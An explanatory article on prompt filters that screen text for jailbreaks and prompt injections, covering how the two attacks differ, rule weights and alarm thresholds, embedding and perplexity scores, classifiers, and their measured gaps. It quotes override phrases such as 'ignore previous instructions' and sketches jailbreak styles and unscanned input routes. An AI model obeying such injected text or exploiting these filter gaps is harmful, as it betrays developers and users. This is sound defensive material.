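# Do prompt filters stop both jailbreaks and prompt injections? How they score prompts and how they are tested

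## What does a prompt filter do, and how do jailbreaks and prompt injections differ?

A prompt filter is a program that checks text for signs of an attack before it reaches a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The filter gives the text a score. If the score is too high, the filter blocks the text, and the sender gets a refusal or an error message instead of an answer.

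Companies use prompt filters because language models do not reliably follow their rules. Models learn in training to refuse certain requests, and developers who build products on them add written instructions, but some wordings get past both. Retraining a model is expensive, and many developers have no access to its internals, but a filter works from outside the model. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) places filters among the defences that run before or after the model generates text and leave its parameters unchanged. The software around the model that does this checking is called a safety wrapper. The prompt filter is the part that examines text before the model answers, and the model behind it is called the target model.

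Filter makers mostly aim to stop two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make the target model break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is text that makes the target model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The two can share much of their wording, so a single filter for both looks feasible. They can also enter the system at different points, as in an assistant that reads email.

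### One request on its way through an email assistant

Suppose that Anna has given an assistant access to her inbox and types, "What does Tom want from me?" The case is invented, but assistants that fetch documents commonly work in this order:

1. The wrapper receives Anna's message and passes it to the prompt filter, which finds nothing wrong with it.
2. The wrapper joins the message to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer wrote and Anna does not see, and sends the whole to the target model.
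3. The target model has no email to work from yet, so it outputs a call to the mail program for Tom's latest message.
4. The wrapper fetches the email, adds its text to the prompt and runs the target model again.
5. The target model writes a summary. Some wrappers check this text as well before Anna reads it.

Anna's message is six words long, but Tom's email, which she didn't write, may run to several hundred. A filter that runs only at step 1 never receives the email, however good it is at recognising attacks. To cover the email, the developer has to run the filter again at step 4 and decide what text to give it. The email alone doesn't show what Anna asked for, while the complete prompt includes the developer's own instructions, which are also commands.

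The target model cannot reliably tell these texts apart on its own. The system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool outputs all reach it as one stream of tokens (fragments of words) with no enforced boundary between them. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points this out in its guide to the risk lists of the security foundation OWASP. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists four routes for injected text: the user's own message, a retrieved document, the assistant's stored memory of an earlier session, and a tool's output. Each route needs its own call to the filter.

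A filter can miss some text even when it runs at the right moment. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that an injected instruction need not be visible to a person, as long as the model parses it. The instruction can also be inside an image, which a filter built for text does not process. Text can also be too long for the filter. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a vendor of such filters, lists maximum inputs of 8,192 tokens for most of its models and 4,096 for the others. A longer email thread does not fit in one pass, so the wrapper must split it or leave part of it unread.

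### Who writes the hostile text, and whose rules it breaks

Two parties set rules for Anna's assistant. The company that trained the target model taught it not to write insults, which stand in here for truly dangerous content. The developer used the system prompt to tell the assistant to deal only with email and to keep that prompt private. Anna adds her own instructions with each request. We can then sort the attacks as follows.

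| Kind of text | Harmless illustration | Who wrote it | Whose rules or instructions it goes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: a plain request for forbidden content, with no trick in the wording | Anna asks outright for an insulting rhyme about Tom | The user | The model maker's |
| Jailbreak | Anna asks for the same rhyme as a speech in a play whose hero has no manners | The user | The model maker's |
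| Direct prompt injection | Anna tells the assistant to drop its earlier instructions and plan her holiday | The user | The developer's |
| Indirect prompt injection: the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result | Tom's email has a line telling any assistant that reads it to end its summary with "pineapple" | A third party | The developer's and the user's |
| Prompt extraction: text meant to make the model reveal its hidden instructions | Anna asks the assistant to repeat its system prompt word for word | Usually the user | The developer's |

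A harmful request by itself contains no attack wording, so a filter that looks for such wording has little to detect. Whether the filter should flag it anyway is a design choice. Datta and Rajasekar think it should not, because existing classifiers often mistake toxic content for a jailbreak attempt, and they built theirs to distinguish the two.

Anna is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection, where the injected line sits in Tom's email, she is the person deceived. The line itself may contain nothing objectionable. "Pineapple" breaks no safety rule. Neither does "please forward the invoice to this address", which is an ordinary request to a colleague but could lead to theft if an assistant with access to the mailbox acts on it. A filter that looks for dangerous subject matter would pass both. One of OWASP's scenarios involves a catalogued flaw in an email assistant, CVE-2024-5184,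 that an attacker could use to inject prompts, reach sensitive information and alter messages.

The harm from a successful prompt extraction depends on what the hidden prompt contains. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who call the attack prompt leakage, rate the harm as low if the prompt contains only general guidance and as serious if it contains passwords or private data. They treat prompt leakage as one of the aims of prompt injection, while OWASP gives it a separate entry in its list of ten risks. According to Respan, OWASP renamed that entry "Hidden Context Exposure" in the August 2026 edition and expanded it to include tool descriptions and retrieved policy text.

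An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. For example, a stranger's email can contain a jailbreak that gets the model to break its maker's rules when a developer's application processes the email. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques but says that an injection can deliver a jailbreak and that jailbreak tactics can help an injection succeed.

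### Where authors draw the line

"Ignore previous instructions" is probably the best-known phrase in attacks on language models, and authors disagree about whether it is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Datta and Rajasekar use it as their example of a jailbreak. They say a jailbreak openly overrides the model's policy constraints, while a prompt injection embeds deceptive commands in otherwise benign text. However, OWASP illustrates direct prompt injection with an attacker who tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its previous guidelines, query private data stores and send emails.

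The phrase alone doesn't show which kind of attack a prompt is. Someone who types it into Anna's assistant to get a holiday plan is trying to override the developer's instructions. Someone who puts it before a request for the insulting rhyme is trying to override the rules that the model learned in training.

OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaking. Its 2025 entry describes a vulnerability in which prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, and it classes jailbreaking as the form of injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Injection doesn't require an attacker under this definition. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a job applicant uses a language model to polish a CV and unknowingly triggers an instruction that the employer had placed in the advertisement to catch AI-written applications. According to Infosecurity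 Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the 2026 edition still defines injection by its effect, which is that input from a legitimate or malicious user changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

Yet OWASP recommends different remedies for the two. Its 2025 text says that safeguards in system prompts and input handling help against prompt injection, but that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. If that is right, a prompt filter is better suited to stopping prompt injection in general than to stopping jailbreaking, which OWASP treats as one form of it.

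Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", has objected for years to merging it with jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a command in its database, and that he meant the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. Willison (2024) argued for the distinction in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. His definitions, reproduced in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe prompt injection as an attack on applications that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. He adds that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection."

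The test gives a clear answer for a bare model with no developer's prompt, where only a jailbreak is possible. It is less decisive in a finished product, where every user message is concatenated with a system prompt. In that case, an attack counts as a prompt injection if it exploits the concatenation. Anna's play about the rude hero would be just as likely to work without a system prompt, so it is still a jailbreak.

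The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a common reference, has moved towards this view. The January 2024 edition put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection*, which takes its definition from the 2025 edition, defines the term much as he does, as an attack that exploits the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt written by a higher-trust party, such as the application's designer. The rest of the taxonomy allows more overlap between the two terms. Cisco, in a post on the 2025 edition, describes misuse (getting a model to produce harmful output) as an attacker's goal, and direct and indirect prompt injection as techniques for achieving it. On that reading, one prompt can be both an injection,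 because of its method, and a jailbreak, because of its purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly distinguish the two terms but allow that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection".

In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, until a discussion on X that included Willison persuaded him that they were separate problems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, draws the line differently, describing prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails or other sources (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). His definition includes Tom's email but not anything Anna types herself.

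The table of attacks above follows Willison in classifying attacks by whose instructions are overridden. Applying his distinction requires knowing where a piece of text came from and what it was joined to. Unless the wrapper also labels the text as, for example, a user's message or an email, a filter that receives only the text must guess from its wording, the basis of Datta and Rajasekar's definition.

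The loose vocabulary also affects published results. Jaiswal and colleagues tested models on 94 prompt-injection and 73 jailbreak scenarios, then labeled the responses "Successful Jailbreak" or "Refusal" for both kinds of attack. Datta and Rajasekar claim that no existing filter distinguishes the two classes, and that most merge them or handle only one. That claim deserves some caution because they were presenting a competing product, but readers of a "jailbreak detection" figure still need to check which attacks the testers counted.

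### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter gives each prompt a pattern score, often from 0 to 1, that measures how strongly the prompt matches signs of attack. It blocks prompts that score above a threshold. The score is based on what the filter's makers already knew about attacks, which might include a list of suspicious phrases or a store of old attack prompts for comparison. Here, "adversarial anchor" means any phrase, marker or stored example of a known attack that a filter uses to score prompts. It is a working term, not a standard one. Datta and Rajasekar write about "trigger" keywords, which are one kind of anchor.

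Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of attack prompts that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Take an imaginary filter and give it 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 71 | 1 |

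At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 8%. At 0.8, the filter refuses seven fewer harmless users but lets 19 more attacks through to the target model. The model may still refuse those 19, so testers of whole systems separately count the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The filter is equally good in both rows, but its owner has chosen a different mix of errors.

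Neither rate means much alone. One of the test sets that Datta and Rajasekar use, garak, contains 6,690 attacks and no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on it. The same filter would be wrong on all 339 prompts in their three NotInject sets, which are all harmless.

A single detection rate can also hide differences between attack types. If the 100 attacks in the table were 50 jailbreaks and 50 prompt injections, a 90% rate could mean that the filter missed five of each, or that it caught every jailbreak but missed ten of the 50 injections.

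Both rates also depend on what the people labeling the prompts count as an attack. Datta and Rajasekar reproduce a prompt from WildGuardTest, a public test set, that asks for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment and ends by telling the model to treat the prompt as its default mode, "overriding all previous requests". WildGuardTest labels it a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar consider it harmless because its purpose is academic, even though their own definition identifies jailbreaks by an explicit override. If a filter flags this prompt, the result counts as a detection under WildGuardTest's label and a false positive under theirs.

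## How does a rule-based filter turn a prompt into a score?

The simplest prompt filters compare each prompt with a list of wordings from known attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes the usual design as a pack of hand-written patterns, each an adversarial anchor with a severity label, plus logic that combines the matches into one result. Munirathinam, an independent researcher who develops an open-source detector, considers such filters fast and precise on attack wording they already contain, but says paraphrased attacks get past them.

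In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) describe the second version of the Instruction Boundary Violation Score in enough detail for a reader to compute it by hand. They treat an attack as an attempt to upset the order of authority among instructions, for example by cancelling earlier ones or posing as the developer. They feed the score into classifiers and also keep it as a record of why a prompt looked suspicious. In their tests, the score brought modest gains on some datasets and none on others.

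### From raw text to matches

A computer compares characters by their codes, so two phrases that look identical to a reader may not match. Filters therefore convert the text to a standard form first, a step called normalisation. The Instruction Boundary Violation Score uses four operations:

1. Unicode NFKC normalisation replaces variant forms of a character, such as extra-wide letters, with the ordinary form.
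2. All letters become lower case.
3. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, disappear.
4. Runs of spaces and line breaks shrink to a single space.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to the companies that run the models, has a rule filter that normalises text more aggressively. It also strips accents, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, and decodes some encoded text. The filter checks both this cleaned copy and the original, and the target model still receives the text as the user wrote it.

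Normalisation can make harmless text resemble an attack. OpenRouter's documentation gives the example of a line that begins with "Systém:", which is ordinary Czech. Once normalisation removes the accent, the filter reports the line as an attempt to imitate a system message.

The filter then looks for matches, usually with regular expressions, which are short patterns that each describe a set of phrases. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten used in its filter. One of them covers 18 phrases by matching "ignore", followed by "previous", "all" or "prior", followed by "instruction", "label" or "classification" in the singular or plural. Catching other wordings takes another pattern or a looser one, and a looser pattern will also match more harmless text.

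### Weights, combinations and deductions

A match is only a yes or a no. To get a score, the filter gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that fire:

S(x) = Σ wᵢ · 1[rule i fires on x]

Here x is the prompt, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't. Some weights are negative, so a rule can also lower the score. Akinrele and Gowda use fixed weights rather than learning them from data. These are the weights for single kinds of wording:

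| Rule family | What it matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Attempts to ignore, forget or replace earlier instructions or safety rules | 3.6 |
| System spoofing | Labels that make the text look like a message from the system, the developer or a tool | 3.1 |
| Evasion | Requests to encode or disguise text, or to avoid detection | 2.8 |
| Tool instruction | Risky commands to tools, such as running hidden commands | 1.8 |
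| Role change | Phrases such as "you are now" or "act as" | 1.2 |
| Harmful domain | Terms from malware, credential theft, weapons and similar subjects | 0.9 |
| Procedural wording | Phrases such as "step by step" | 0.4 |

Harmless prompts can contain override phrases. Anna might type "ignore previous instructions" to her email assistant because she has changed her mind about the length of a summary. Interaction terms therefore add weight when several kinds of suspicious wording occur together. An override plus system spoofing adds 2.4, and another 2.6 if the spoofing label and an override verb are within 140 characters of each other. Evasion adds 2.0 alongside an override, spoofing or a tool instruction, and 2.2 alongside harmful-domain terms. Prompts with the combinations that Akinrele and Gowda consider most specific to attacks get a further 1.0.

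These additions can nearly double a score. An override and a spoofed system label score 3.6 + 3.1 = 6.7 before any additions. If the two occur close together, the filter adds 2.4 + 2.6 + 1.0 = 6.0, for a total of 12.7.

One interaction weight is uncertain. It applies when harmful-domain terms and procedural wording occur with evasion or a risky tool instruction. A text conversion of the paper gives it as 8.0, which may be a misreading of 0.8. A weight of 8.0 would be more than twice that of an override, yet Akinrele and Gowda write that overrides and spoofing receive the strongest weights. None of their scored examples uses this weight, so the examples don't show which value is correct. A prompt with one match each for harmful-domain terms, evasion and procedural wording would score 8.1 with a weight of 0.8 and 15.3 with a weight of 8.0.

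Suppressors reduce the score of prompts that seem to discuss attacks rather than attempt them. The score falls by 1.2 if the prompt mentions a harmless context such as research, homework or defensive security, and by 1.0 if it discusses system prompts, jailbreak detection or similar subjects. It also falls by 0.4 for prompts above 220 tokens and by 0.6 for those above 320, presumably because longer text is more likely to match a rule by accident.

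Neither deduction for context applies if the prompt also contains override, evasion or harmful-domain wording. Without that condition, an attacker could lower the score of any prompt by mentioning homework. But the condition also withholds the deduction from many of the harmless prompts that need it most. If a teacher quotes "ignore previous instructions" in a question about computer security, the quote counts as override wording, so the prompt gets no deduction for its educational context. The same would happen to the WildGuardTest prompt about translating a novel for a class if an override rule matched its closing phrase.

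### What the alarm responds to

Besides the total, the scheme has a yes-or-no alarm, which Akinrele and Gowda call a tripwire. It goes off if any of these conditions holds:

- the prompt contains both an override and system spoofing;
- a spoofing label and an override verb occur within 140 characters of each other;
- the prompt contains both harmful-domain and evasion wording, and scores at least 5.0;
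- the prompt contains at least two of override, spoofing, evasion and risky tool use, and scores at least 7.0;
- the score is at least 9.0, whatever produced it.

One of the paper's examples tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, then to convert a secret word to base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters, and send the result. The first part fires an override rule and the second fires an evasion rule. Because the two occur together, the interaction term fires as well:

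3.6 (override) + 2.8 (evasion) + 2.0 (interaction) = 8.4

The alarm goes off because the prompt has two of the four major signals and a score above 7.0. Without the interaction term, the two rules would give a score of only 6.4, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

Another example is a direct request for the next steps in using a known exploit to gain higher privileges on a computer. It matches the harmful-domain rule, which adds 0.9. The phrase "next steps" counts as procedural wording, but the scheme adds weight for such wording only when it appears with stronger evidence, so it adds nothing here. The total of 0.9 does not trigger the alarm.

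The score measures whether a prompt's wording looks like an attempt to change whose instructions the model follows, not how dangerous the request is. This is why the first prompt, a request for one secret word that may or may not protect anything important, scores higher than the second, a request for help with breaking into a computer. The second request is harmful but contains no such attempt, so a developer who wants to block it needs a filter for dangerous content or a target model that refuses.

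This limits what the score can do in Akinrele and Gowda's own experiments, because they count harmful prompts as attacks too. Their training set, for example, includes harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection.

The weights also give prompt injections higher scores than some jailbreaks. The paper scores a well-known type of jailbreak that tells the model to act as a character with no restrictions. An override rule (3.6) and a role-change rule (1.2) fire, for a total of 4.8, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Changing the model's role is central to this jailbreak, but the role-change rule has only a third of the override rule's weight. The low weight may be justified, because people often ask a model to act as a tutor or an interviewer. Still, an owner who relied on the alarm alone would stop the request for the secret word and let this jailbreak through.

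The filter does flag a jailbreak written as fiction, which asks for a story about pensioners who exploit credit card systems "without getting caught". The scheme counts that phrase as evasion wording, although it refers to the characters and not to avoiding a filter. With the harmful-domain match, the interaction and the extra 1.0, the parts add up to 6.9. The paper gives 6.5, and the difference of 0.4 equals the deduction for a prompt of more than 220 tokens. The exploit request, which scored 0.9, also asks for help with concealment, but no evasion rule matched its wording, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from phrasing.

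The scheme makes each result easy to explain because it stores the names of the rules that fired. An operator who receives a complaint can see that a prompt scored 8.4 because of an override, an encoding request and their combination. The operator can then judge whether the match was reasonable and change the rule if it wasn't.

### Adding similarity to stored attacks

A filter can also compare a text with examples of attacks. Apurba and colleagues do this in a system that classifies network traffic. For each new connection, the system retrieves records of similar traffic and gives them to a language model, which labels the new traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. Someone who can add text to those records could plant an indirect prompt injection in them.

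The detector combines its ten regular expressions with eight hand-written sentences that resemble injections. It uses an embedding model to convert each sentence, and each retrieved record, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. The score for a record d is:

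s = 0.5 · 1[rule] + 0.5 · max cos(d, eᵢ)

The first part of the score is 0.5 if any of the ten rules fires. The second part is half the similarity between the record and the closest of the eight sentences, e₁ to e₈.

Suppose no rule fires on a record and its closest stored sentence has a similarity of 0.8. The score is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, whereas a filter that used only rules would give the record 0. If a rule had also fired, the score would be 0.9.

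The rules largely determine the score despite the equal weights. Without a rule match, no record can score above 0.5, even if it repeats a stored sentence word for word. With a match, a record scores at least 0.5 unless its similarity to the closest stored sentence is negative. If a developer used this score to block records and set the threshold at 0.6, a high similarity alone would never be enough to block one.

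Apurba and colleagues use the score to lower a record's search ranking, not to block the record. They add the score to two other penalties, multiply the sum by 0.3 and subtract the result from the ranking. Our record with a score of 0.4 would lose 0.12 and might move down the list, but the language model could still read it. In their tests with five records, one of which contained an injection, the attack changed the model's answer in only 0.6% to 2.4% of cases, which they attribute to the four clean records. When the system retrieved only the record with the injection, the attack succeeded in 35% to 55% of cases, and the score made no difference because there were no other records to rank it against.

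Reordering the five records made the system classify traffic less accurately for three of the five attack texts, because moving the suspicious record also changed the order of the others. The experiment is also a weak test of the eight stored sentences. They all paraphrase the five attack texts, so it can't show how well they would detect an attack their writers had not seen.

### A rule filter in commercial use

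OpenRouter's filter uses a simpler score than either of these. OpenRouter describes the filter as a set of more than 30 regular expressions, drawn from OWASP's guidance on preventing prompt injection and from other sources. The published description mentions no weights. One match triggers whatever action the developer has chosen, so the pattern score is in effect either 0 or 1, with no threshold to adjust.

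The developer can choose among three actions. "Flag" records the match and sends the request on unchanged. "Redact" replaces the matching words with a placeholder and sends the rest. "Block" rejects the whole request before it reaches the model. OpenRouter advises developers to start with "flag" on their own traffic, since a legitimate prompt about security testing may match a pattern. Developers can also exempt phrases they know to be safe.

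The filter also accepts a small misspelling in a keyword if the corrected phrase would match one of its existing patterns. This restriction keeps the filter from becoming much broader than its original list, so correcting the spelling can't help catch an attack that uses different words.

By default, the filter reads the text of every message in a request, including system messages, earlier answers and the results of tools. A developer can limit it to the user's messages. According to OpenRouter, the material that it does not scan includes:

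- files, images and audio;
- tool-call arguments sent as a structured object instead of a string;
- the model's reasoning text from earlier turns, and a field for predicted output;
- special blocks, in the formats of particular model providers, that carry search results, documents or tool results.

OpenRouter says this list is incomplete. In Anna's case, the filter would check Tom's email if the wrapper sent it as the text of a tool result. The email would reach the target model unchecked if the wrapper attached it as a file or put it in one of the special blocks, or if the developer had limited the filter to the user's messages.

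OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* page says, "Pattern screening is a filter, not a security boundary", and tells developers to keep permission checks and human approval at the point where tools run. An earlier version, from June 2026, did not contain that warning, though it did say that new or sophisticated attacks might escape the patterns. It also said the filter checked "all user-supplied message content" but did not list what it left out. The newer text makes it much clearer which parts of a request developers still have to protect by other means.

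### Searching the web with 3,963 phrases

Rules take little compute, so they can run on a very large amount of text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) used them in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* to look for injections on the public web. They collected phrases from research papers, industry reports and published attacks, then made variants by swapping verbs, targets and other parts, so "instructions" might become "commands". This gave them 3,963 different phrases.

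They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Learned detectors would have needed too much computation at this scale, so they used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in one pass through each text. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which are search services for internet-connected devices and servers.

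Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 of the search's 31,206 matches as prompt injections. On Common Crawl alone, they confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches, or 43%. Many of the other matches came from tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles that discussed prompt injection.

Most matches on Common Crawl were false alarms, even though the rules very rarely matched harmless pages. About 10,700 of the 1.2 billion addresses had a match but no confirmed injection, or roughly nine in a million. Real injections were even rarer, appearing on 9,676 pages. When attacks are this rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is tiny.

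The matched phrase alone could not tell the two apart, so Khodayari and colleagues also recorded 1,000 characters of context for each match and where on the page it occurred, for example in visible text, a comment or a code sample. They grouped matches with the same features, inspected and labeled a random sample of 1,000 groups, and applied those labels to similar cases. They opened representative pages from unresolved groups in a browser and reviewed the remaining cases one by one. Two reviewers split the work and cross-checked a sample of 200 entries from each. The final test was whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated system or merely described or quoted one.

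They made an exception for HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. They counted every match there as an injection, reasoning that such phrases have no normal use in a header. This assumption is reasonable, but 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed cases on Common Crawl depend on it. In the pages themselves, which are closer to what an assistant reads when it opens a website, only about 30% of matches turned out to be injections.

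Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common was an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. A filter that matches phrases is well suited to such repetition. However, Khodayari and colleagues found these injections by searching for such phrases, which may partly explain why 99% of them were direct attempts to override the model's task. An injection that used none of the 3,963 phrases would not appear in their data, so the study doesn't show what share of the web's injections the rules caught.

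## How do learned filters score a prompt?

A rule-based filter misses any attack that uses none of the phrases on its list. Learned filters replace the list with a model. Some use a general language model not trained to spot attacks, and others use a classifier trained on thousands of labeled prompts. Each produces a number or a yes-or-no answer that the wrapper can act on, but a score of 0.9 means different things in different designs.

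### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can run a finished prompt through it and read off the probability of each token that actually came next. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, write the score as:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

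Here n is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 10 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000. The filter blocks text with a perplexity above the threshold.

Alon and Kamfonas proposed this filter in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). It suits jailbreaks that end in machine-generated text resembling gibberish, because a language model assigns such text very low probability. But the formula averages over the whole prompt, so ordinary text can mask a short gibberish ending. If 180 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10, and the 20 gibberish tokens after them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20. According to *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt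 injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024), Jain and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by splitting the text into windows and checking each one. A window that held only the 20 gibberish tokens would score about 10,000.

Chen and colleagues tested perplexity on several jailbreak families. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 1 means that every attack ranks above every harmless prompt, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results with Llama2-7B as the target model:

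| Jailbreak family | AUC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Machine-generated, with an unreadable ending | 0.97 |
| Machine-generated, in readable text | 0.82 |
| Hand-written, in forms that safety training did not cover | 0.69 |
| Hand-written, setting the model's instructions against its safety rules | 0.53 |
| Encoded requests | 0.007 |

An AUC of 0.007 is far worse than guessing, because it means an encoded attack had a higher perplexity than a harmless prompt in fewer than one pair in 100. The larger Llama2-13B gave almost the same range of AUCs, from 0.96 for unreadable endings to 0.02 for encoded requests.

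Perplexity can rank an attack below harmless text because it measures predictability, not intent. Chen and colleagues explain that the encoded attacks are easy to predict because they have a fixed format and include hand-written examples. Real questions from users vary much more, so their perplexity is relatively high. A developer could also block text with unusually low perplexity, which would catch these encoded attacks but not the hand-written prompts at 0.53, whose perplexity is about the same as that of harmless text.

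A good ranking can still lead to poor blocking if the threshold is wrong. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter in front of a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The filter caught 38% of the attacks with unreadable endings and none from the other five families. The paper attributes these results to thresholds that came from outside datasets and did not carry over to these attacks.

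### Classifiers over sentence embeddings

The filter for network records compared embeddings with those of eight stored sentences. A trained classifier also takes an embedding as its input, but it learns from many more examples. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

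Here e is the embedding, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until attacks in the training set tend to score high and harmless prompts low. The filter's adversarial anchors are its training examples, although it no longer stores them individually.

Ayub and Majumdar trained and tested classifiers on 467,057 different prompts, about 24% of which were attacks. They used three embedding models, which turn a prompt into 384, 1,024 or 1,536 numbers. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, attacks and harmless prompts overlapped with no clear boundary. Logistic regression can only divide the prompts with a flat boundary, and its best AUC was 0.637. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.764. Each tree sorts prompts through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual numbers in the embedding.

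For the random forest, they also report a precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and a recall (another name for the detection rate) of about 0.87 each. These figures don't fit the AUC, because with this mix of prompts, a classifier that caught 87% of attacks and was right in 87% of its alarms would have an AUC of at least 0.83. Most likely, the precision and recall are averages over attacks and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each, and the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. If so, the best classifier caught only about 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. Most prompts in the study were harmless, so even a filter that flagged nothing would get an average recall of about 0.76.

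The test was also fairly easy. Ayub and Majumdar set aside a random 20% of the prompts for testing, so training and test prompts came from the same six public collections. One collection supplied 97% of the prompts before they removed duplicates. A classifier could do well by learning patterns specific to that collection.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

To build an embedding classifier, developers train only a small classifier on the embedding model's output and leave the embedding model unchanged. In fine-tuning, they train the language model too. They start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language, often one from the BERT family, which reads text but doesn't write replies. They add an output layer with one value for "harmless" and one for "attack", then continue training on labeled prompts.

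The model turns the two values into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of "attack" is the pattern score. Training usually adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss, which for each prompt is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For an attack, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "attack" a probability of 0.1.

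A score of 0.98 from such a classifier means that the prompt strongly resembles text labeled as an attack in the training data. In real traffic, fewer than 98 out of 100 prompts with that score could be attacks, because attacks may be much rarer there than in the training set.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a filter of this type. Meta presents it with *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source set of security tools for agents, which are assistants that act on material such as web pages and emails. Meta says it uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and describes it as a final layer of defence. Use in production shows that a filter is practical to run, but it doesn't show how many attacks the filter stops.

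Fomin (2026) notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* that Prompt Guard 2 accepts only text and has no way to represent tool schemas, the descriptions of the tools that an assistant can use. In Anna's case, the wrapper could give it the text of Tom's email but not the information that the assistant can forward messages. A line asking the reader to forward an invoice would look the same with or without that ability. Fomin therefore left Prompt Guard 2 out of his tests on tool-using agents. On other attacks, its detection rate ranged from all password-extraction attempts to little more than a third of indirect injections.

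Training data can matter more than the underlying model. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, tested two other classifiers, which ProtectAI and Deepset each made by fine-tuning the same model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on prompt injections. ProtectAI's flagged 8% of indirect injections and 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's flagged more than 99.9% of the injections, but also 82.4% of the harmless prompts. Fomin ran each with its default settings, so a different threshold might narrow the gap.

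An earlier version of Prompt Guard, from 2024, had a similar problem within jailbreaks alone. Zhang and colleagues found that it blocked every prompt in a hand-written set and none in a multilingual set, which they think is probably because it overfit to its training data. They also measured a delay of more than 10 seconds per prompt. That is surprisingly slow, since the model added only about 1 GB of memory and a judge based on a full-sized language model took under a second in the same tests. These timings come from a single research set-up, so they are a poor guide to what a developer would see.

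### Language models as judges

A developer can also use a language model to judge whether a prompt is an attack. The model receives instructions and the text to examine, and it returns a verdict. It needs no special training, and the developer can change what it looks for by editing the instructions. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same model may give different verdicts on the same prompt.

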